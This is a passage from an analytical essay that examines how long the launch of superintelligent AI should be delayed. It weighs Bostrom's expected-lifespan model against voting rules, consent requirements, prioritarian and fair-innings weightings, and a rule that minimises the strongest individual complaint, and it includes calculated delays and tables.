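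Patients who expect to recover can upset this ordering. A 50-year-old facing a dangerous operation this year may rank waiting 9.5 years first, launching now second and waiting one year last. An 80-year-old ranks launching now first, one year second and 9.5 years last. A 60-year-old ranks one year narrowly ahead of 9.5 years, with launching now last. If these were the only three kinds of voter and none had a majority, each date would lose a two-way vote to one of the others, and the result would depend on the order of the votes.

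Such a circle is possible in theory but unlikely in practice. A small group of patients could cause one only if everyone else were almost evenly split between launching now and waiting. In the base case, about 85% of the world would do better with a ten-year wait than with an immediate launch, so recovering patients are far too few to cause a circle. Newborns in poor countries have similar two-peaked preferences, because their death rate falls steeply after the first year, but they are also a small group.

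### A small risk to all, or certain death for some

Both rules start from each person's own chance of survival, which has a consequence many people find disturbing. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could more generally stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader of the paper argued that this remark undermines the whole analysis. If a 10% risk that everyone dies counts the same in the model as the certain death of 10% of people, then the model's 97% limit for launching now or never also justifies killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years.

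The reader then argued that the shared gamble is the worse deal for someone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it may leave no survivors. If a fixed share of people die for certain, the rest can have children and carry on human culture. Since almost everyone would call the certain killing horrible, the reader concluded that working out the best date for the gamble was like working out the best time "to enact horror".

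Bostrom denied ever calling a 97% risk acceptable and gave two reasons to treat the deals differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. Second, a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The reader admitted overlooking the second point but did not think it made the argument work.

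At the best date, summing everyone's interests makes a 7.3% risk of death for the 7.7 billion people still alive exactly as bad as the certain death of 7.3% of them, or about 560 million people. A voter who cares only about their own survival would also be indifferent between the two. The objection therefore applies to both rules, and adding up self-interest differently would not remove it.

Bostrom's first reply has some force because nobody chooses the victims of a failed launch, but it is weakened by the fact that someone in his model chooses the launch date. The point about equality works against him, if anything. Few people would prefer a 7% chance that everyone dies to the certainty that 7% of people die just because the first is more equal.

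The more weight people give to humanity's survival, the further the objection moves the launch date. Suppose survival counts as a fixed bonus, as in the earlier calculation for a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. A bonus worth a tenth as much as 1,400 years for each person now alive moves the best delay for the sum from 9.5 years to about 10.2. A bonus worth the full amount moves it to about 15 years, and one worth ten times as much moves it to about 29. The reader is right that a slight concern for the future makes the shared gamble worse than the certain killing, but it hardly changes when to launch.

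### What would consent require?

Häggström's demand for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people is about who has the right to impose the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks is probably too much to ask.

Whether a majority would consent to a launch depends on the alternative. If the only choices were to launch today or never, nearly everyone who cared only about their own expected years would accept today's 20% risk, since launching would increase those years at any risk below about 94%. A referendum worded this way would not protect people from a reckless launch date. They would be protected only if they could also choose a later launch, and the vote would then produce the dates above.

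Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority must be. The next table uses two-thirds and covers two rules. Under the first, nobody may launch until two-thirds of people alive today would want no further delay. Under the second, launch goes ahead unless two-thirds want to keep waiting.

| Rule | Deciding age, everyone votes | Delay | Deciding age, adults only | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds must back the launch | 21 | 23.7 years | 34 | 17.1 years |
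| Simple majority | 31 | 18.5 | 42 | 13.0 |
| Two-thirds must back further waiting | 44 | 12.3 | 52 | 8.6 |

Switching the default between waiting and launching changes the result by more than 11 years if everyone votes, and by more than eight if only adults do. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default. If companies may launch unless governments agree to stop them, launching is the default, and the people who want to wait need the large majority.

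## Should the interests of the old and the sick count for more?

Adding up everyone's expected years gives a best common delay of about 9.5 years in the base case. That sum counts a year gained by a healthy child the same as a year gained by a dying patient. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Giving that extra weight would change the best delay, but whether it becomes shorter or longer depends on who counts as worse off, and these philosophers disagree about that.

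### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. If the family moved to the city, the disabled child would get special treatment. If they moved to a suburb, the healthy child would benefit more than the disabled child would in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) generalized this into the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Calculations based on this view use prioritarian weighting, which multiplies each person's gains and losses by a number that is larger for the worse off.

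Parfit distinguishes the Priority View from a belief in equality. People at high altitude find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, not because others are lower down. Likewise, on the Priority View, a benefit to a badly off person matters just as much if nobody else is better off. Someone who valued equality for its own sake would have to see something good in a failed launch, since it leaves nobody with more years ahead than anyone else, but on the Priority View there is nothing good about it.

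Parfit also says that the view doesn't specify how much priority the worse off should get, which is a matter of judgement. Any weight, including those below, is therefore only an illustration.

Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting, which counts the interests of the worse off for more, shortens the best common delay because the worse off have less to lose and less time to wait. In the base case, nearly all of this effect comes from their having less time, because a poor quality of life barely changes anyone's best delay unless they also discount the future.

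### A population of two groups

The calculations in this section are also new and use Bostrom's formulas. Suppose 90% of people have a death rate of 0.3% a year, like a 47-year-old on the reference mortality curve, and 10% have a rate of 4.5%, like a 78-year-old. Both rates stay fixed until launch. If each group chose for itself, the low-risk group would wait about 21 years and the high-risk group would launch today.

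The common threshold has the same form as before, p* = (H − m₁) / (H + r), but H is now a weighted average of the death rates of people still alive. If each high-risk person counts w times as much as a low-risk person, then

H = (0.9 × A × 0.3% + w × 0.1 × B × 4.5%) / (0.9 × A + w × 0.1 × B)

where A and B are the shares of the low-risk and high-risk groups still alive. With equal weights, the threshold meets the catastrophe probability after 14.8 years. By then A is 96%, B is 51% and H is 0.54%, which gives a threshold of 4.2%.

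| Weight on each high-risk person | Common delay | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected years, low-risk person | Expected years, high-risk person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 17.8 years | 3.1% | 1,304 | 621 |
| Equal | 14.8 | 4.2% | 1,297 | 700 |
| Double | 10.5 | 6.6% | 1,277 | 823 |
| Five times | 4.2 | 12.8% | 1,209 | 1,014 |

Counting each high-risk person five times as much as a low-risk person gives each high-risk person about 314 more expected years than equal weights do, and each low-risk person about 88 fewer. Because low-risk people are nine times as numerous, the average person loses about 48 expected years. An immediate launch is best only if each high-risk person counts more than about 12 times as much as a low-risk one.

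A common shortcut keeps H at its starting value. It gives a delay of about 12 years when everyone counts equally, 8 when high-risk people count double and 3.4 when they count five times as much. These delays are too short for this example, because high-risk people die faster and their share of the survivors falls from 10% to under 6% in 14.8 years. In a real population, ageing counteracts this decline, as healthy people keep moving into the high-risk group.

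Given the world's age structure and the reference curve, doubling the weight of everyone aged 65 or over shortens the common delay from about 9.5 years to about seven. Giving them five times the weight shortens it to about three years, and giving them half the weight lengthens it to about 11.5.

Family ties weaken the effect of giving extra weight to the old. Bostrom notes that this also gives extra weight to the people they care about, who are mostly younger, but he calls the effect "quite subtle and second-order". The effect is larger in close families. If a grandparent's interests count double, and grandparent and grandchild each value the other's life as much as their own, both lives have a total weight of three, so neither has priority. If each values the other's life half as much as their own, the grandparent's life counts only 1.25 times as much as the grandchild's.

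### Who is worse off?

Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the time or to those who are worse off in their lives as a whole. In his examples he assumes that these are the same people, but in the choice of a launch date they often aren't. An 80-year-old with a failing heart is badly off now but may have had a long and happy life. Bostrom considers four ways of using length of life to decide who is worse off. The table applies them to four people, using the reference curve for the healthy ones and assuming that nobody ever launches.

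| Person | Expected years left | Years already lived | Expected total lifespan | Expected years short of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 20 | 59 | 20 | 79 | 3 |
| Aged 35, with five years left on average | 5 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Healthy, aged 50 | 31 | 50 | 81 | 1.5 |
| Healthy, aged 80 | 9 | 80 | 89 | 0 |

If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the interests of the sick 35-year-old and the 80-year-old count for more, and the best delay gets shorter. Bostrom's argument works best on this measure. But it would also give a healthy 95-year-old, who has about four years left, a stronger claim than a 25-year-old whose illness leaves them five. Few people would accept that, and Bostrom doesn't consider such a case.

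Counting the years people have already lived has the opposite effect. The young have had the least life so far, so their interests count for more and the pace slows. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is one dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. To Bostrom, their claims seem equal or, if not, the 20-year-old's seems stronger, because the 20-year-old has only ten years left.

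*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that people strongly preferred to save younger lives, even when the person saved would live equally long afterwards. However, in most such choices the younger person would also die at a younger age if nobody saved them. In Bostrom's example both patients would die at 30, so the finding doesn't show that people would side with the 10-year-old.

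Judging by total lifespan gives the two patients equal claims, and Bostrom prefers this to counting years already lived. He expects it to favor faster AI development in rich countries. He thinks total life expectancy is lowest at around age 80, because the young can look forward to decades of medical progress and the very old have already outlived most of their generation. Since far more people are under 80 than over it, younger people would generally have longer total lifespans, so their interests would count for less.

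But expected age at death seems to be lowest much earlier in life. On the reference curve, an 80-year-old can expect to reach 89 and a 20-year-old only 79. If death rates fall by 0.73% a year, as in the US Social Security Administration's middle projection, the 20-year-old can expect to reach 83 and the 80-year-old nearly 90. The lowest figure is then about 82.5, for people in their early forties. Healthy old people are therefore the best off by this measure, but weighting people's interests in proportion to these differences would move the common date by only a couple of months. Illness makes a much larger difference. The sick 35-year-old will live half as long as anyone else in the table, so the measure supports an early launch mainly for the sake of people who are young and gravely ill.

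A breakthrough in ordinary medicine could restore Bostrom's conclusion. If people expected medicine to end ageing in 40 years even without a launch, those likely to live that long could look forward to enormously long lives. Most people now over 60 would die before the cure and be far worse off, so weighting by total lifespan would strongly favour the old.

Bostrom's last measure is the "full cup" view that a life is complete at about 70. It gives more weight to the interests of the young, because they may never get the full share of life that the old have already had. It also lengthens the delay that is best for young people themselves. Bostrom accepts that the best common delay would become significantly longer.

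He rejects the measure because he thinks its appeal comes from the hardships of old age, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues' hospital patients, whose reluctance to give up time is good evidence that people over 70 value their lives. But it doesn't show that those years should count as much as a child's chance to grow up.

### Fair innings

An older argument in medical ethics gives the young priority without denying that later years are valuable. The philosopher John Harris made it in his 1985 book *The Value of Life*, and the health economist Alan Williams developed it. Williams (1997) describes it in *Intergenerational Equity* as the view that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps 70 years, so that anyone who gets less has been "cheated" and anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time".

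Harris would give everyone below a threshold of 70 equal priority over older people, so he would agree with Bostrom that the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old have equal claims. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains that Williams instead proposed weighting gains in healthy years to reduce inequality in people's lifetime totals. His version gives more weight to a patient who will die at 40 than to one who will die at 65.

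Bostrom distinguishes fair innings from the full cup. A fair innings depends on the normal lifespan, so if people normally lived to 500, a fair share of life would grow to match. This weakens the fair innings argument as a reason to put the young first. If a normal life were 1,400 years, an 80-year-old would have had about 6% of a fair share and a 20-year-old a little over 1%, so both would be far short of it. A defender could reply that nobody is yet entitled to a lifespan that only a successful launch would make normal.

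The argument has had some influence on hospitals, but *Systemising triage*, a review of guidelines for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, found it in only a few of them. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society put younger patients first when clinical priority was similar, and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee divided patients into five age ranges. The Spanish health ministry rejected the criterion as a violation of equal human dignity, and Belgium's advisory committee on bioethics also rejected it.

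Defenders of giving priority to the young answer the charge of discrimination by saying that age differs from race or sex, because everyone who is old now was once young and had the same priority. This is a good answer for hospital beds, since a lasting policy would treat each person first as young and later as old. It fails for an AI launch, which happens only once. Today's 80-year-olds were 30 in the 1970s, when there was no launch to delay for their sake, so the policy would harm them without ever having benefited them.

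Davies (2023) makes a different objection in *Healthcare Priorities*, arguing that fairness can't justify low priority for the old as a group because their lives have varied so much, partly through injustices of class, race, gender and disability. An 80-year-old may have spent decades in poverty or pain. But he sees a possible, limited case for giving children high priority, since those who die in childhood are always among the worst off. In the base case, giving everyone under 18 double weight would lengthen the common delay from about 9.5 years to just under 12.

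By contrast, *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* defends a role for age if society should give everyone the chance of an equally long and good life. The same study found only a moderate correlation between patients' age in years and their biological age, which supports Davies's doubts about treating the old as one group. According to *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?*, several scholars have shown that all the common principles of fair distribution, as usually interpreted, favour younger life over older when other things are equal.

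In a hospital, saving a 20-year-old usually gains more years than saving a 60-year-old, which is why Harris called it ageist to ration care by years gained. After a successful launch, both would have the same 1,400 years ahead, so saving either would gain the same number. Even in ordinary medicine, counting years doesn't always favour the young. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* notes that vaccinating the oldest people against COVID-19 saved the most lives and the most years of life in the United States, Germany and South Korea. The years saved per dose depended on a person's death rate multiplied by their remaining years. On the reference curve, that product is about four times as large at 80 as at 50.

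Another argument for favouring the young is based on what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. With one ventilator for a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, they would give it to the 20-year-old, who has more years to gain. If they were choosing a launch date and wanted the longest life on average, they would pick the date that maximises everyone's total years of life, about 9.5 years away. So the reasoning that favours the young in a hospital gives neither the young nor the old extra weight in choosing a launch date.

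### Prospects or final lives?

Bostrom gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor if nobody launches. Williams stresses that the fair innings argument is about outcomes, and Parfit also compares how well off people would be in each outcome. By that standard, the people who need priority include those who would die young because of a failed launch.

Giving more weight to people who have lived fewer years can favor a later launch rather than an earlier one. Suppose an extra year of life counts in inverse proportion to the length of the life it extends, so a year that takes someone from 10 to 11 matters eight times as much as one that takes someone from 80 to 81. The death of a 10-year-old then counts about 1.8 times as much as the death of an 80-year-old. With this weighting, the best common delay is nearly 12 years instead of 9.5, because old people who die while waiting have already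 had long lives, while a failed launch would kill more than two billion children.

Many other weightings are possible, but the difference doesn't depend much on the exact form. Prioritarian weighting clearly shortens the best delay only if it applies to people's prospects and measures those prospects by the years people have left. Giving priority to people whose lives turn out short tends to lengthen the delay, unless most of them would die of illness before the launch.

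### The strongest complaint

Every weighting so far adds people's interests together, so small gains for many can still outweigh a very large loss for a few. Another rule is to choose the date that makes the strongest objection from any individual as weak as possible. This resembles an idea of Nagel's, quoted by Parfit, that an arrangement must be acceptable first from the standpoint of everyone's most basic claims.

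The result depends on what makes a complaint strong. If the people with the worst prospects have the strongest complaint, that is always the high-risk group in the two-group example, because its members can expect fewer years than the others whatever the delay. The rule then requires an immediate launch. If a complaint's strength instead depends on how many expected years a person loses compared with launching on their own best date, the best delay is about four years, when people in both groups lose about 100 years. The sizes of the groups don't affect either answer.

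Ignoring how many people are affected lets extreme cases set the launch date. With everyone from newborns to healthy 90-year-olds included, the second version of the rule gives a delay of about two years, which leaves both the youngest and the oldest roughly 235 expected years short. Adding a single 100-year-old cuts the delay to about 11 months, and adding a patient with a week to live cuts it to about two days if cures arrive on launch day. If cures arrive five years after launch, that patient has almost nothing to gain and so no strong complaint. The strongest complaint among the sick then comes from people with about six years left, and the best delay is about three and a half years.

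This rule is less demanding than unanimous consent, which Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* says would amount to a ban. Somebody will object to any date, and the rule only limits how large the worst-placed person's complaint can be. It also treats a child killed by a launch and a patient who dies of disease while waiting as having the same kind of complaint, though many people think killing someone is worse than letting them die. If complaints about exposure to the launch counted double, the delay in the two-group example would rise from four years to 5.7.
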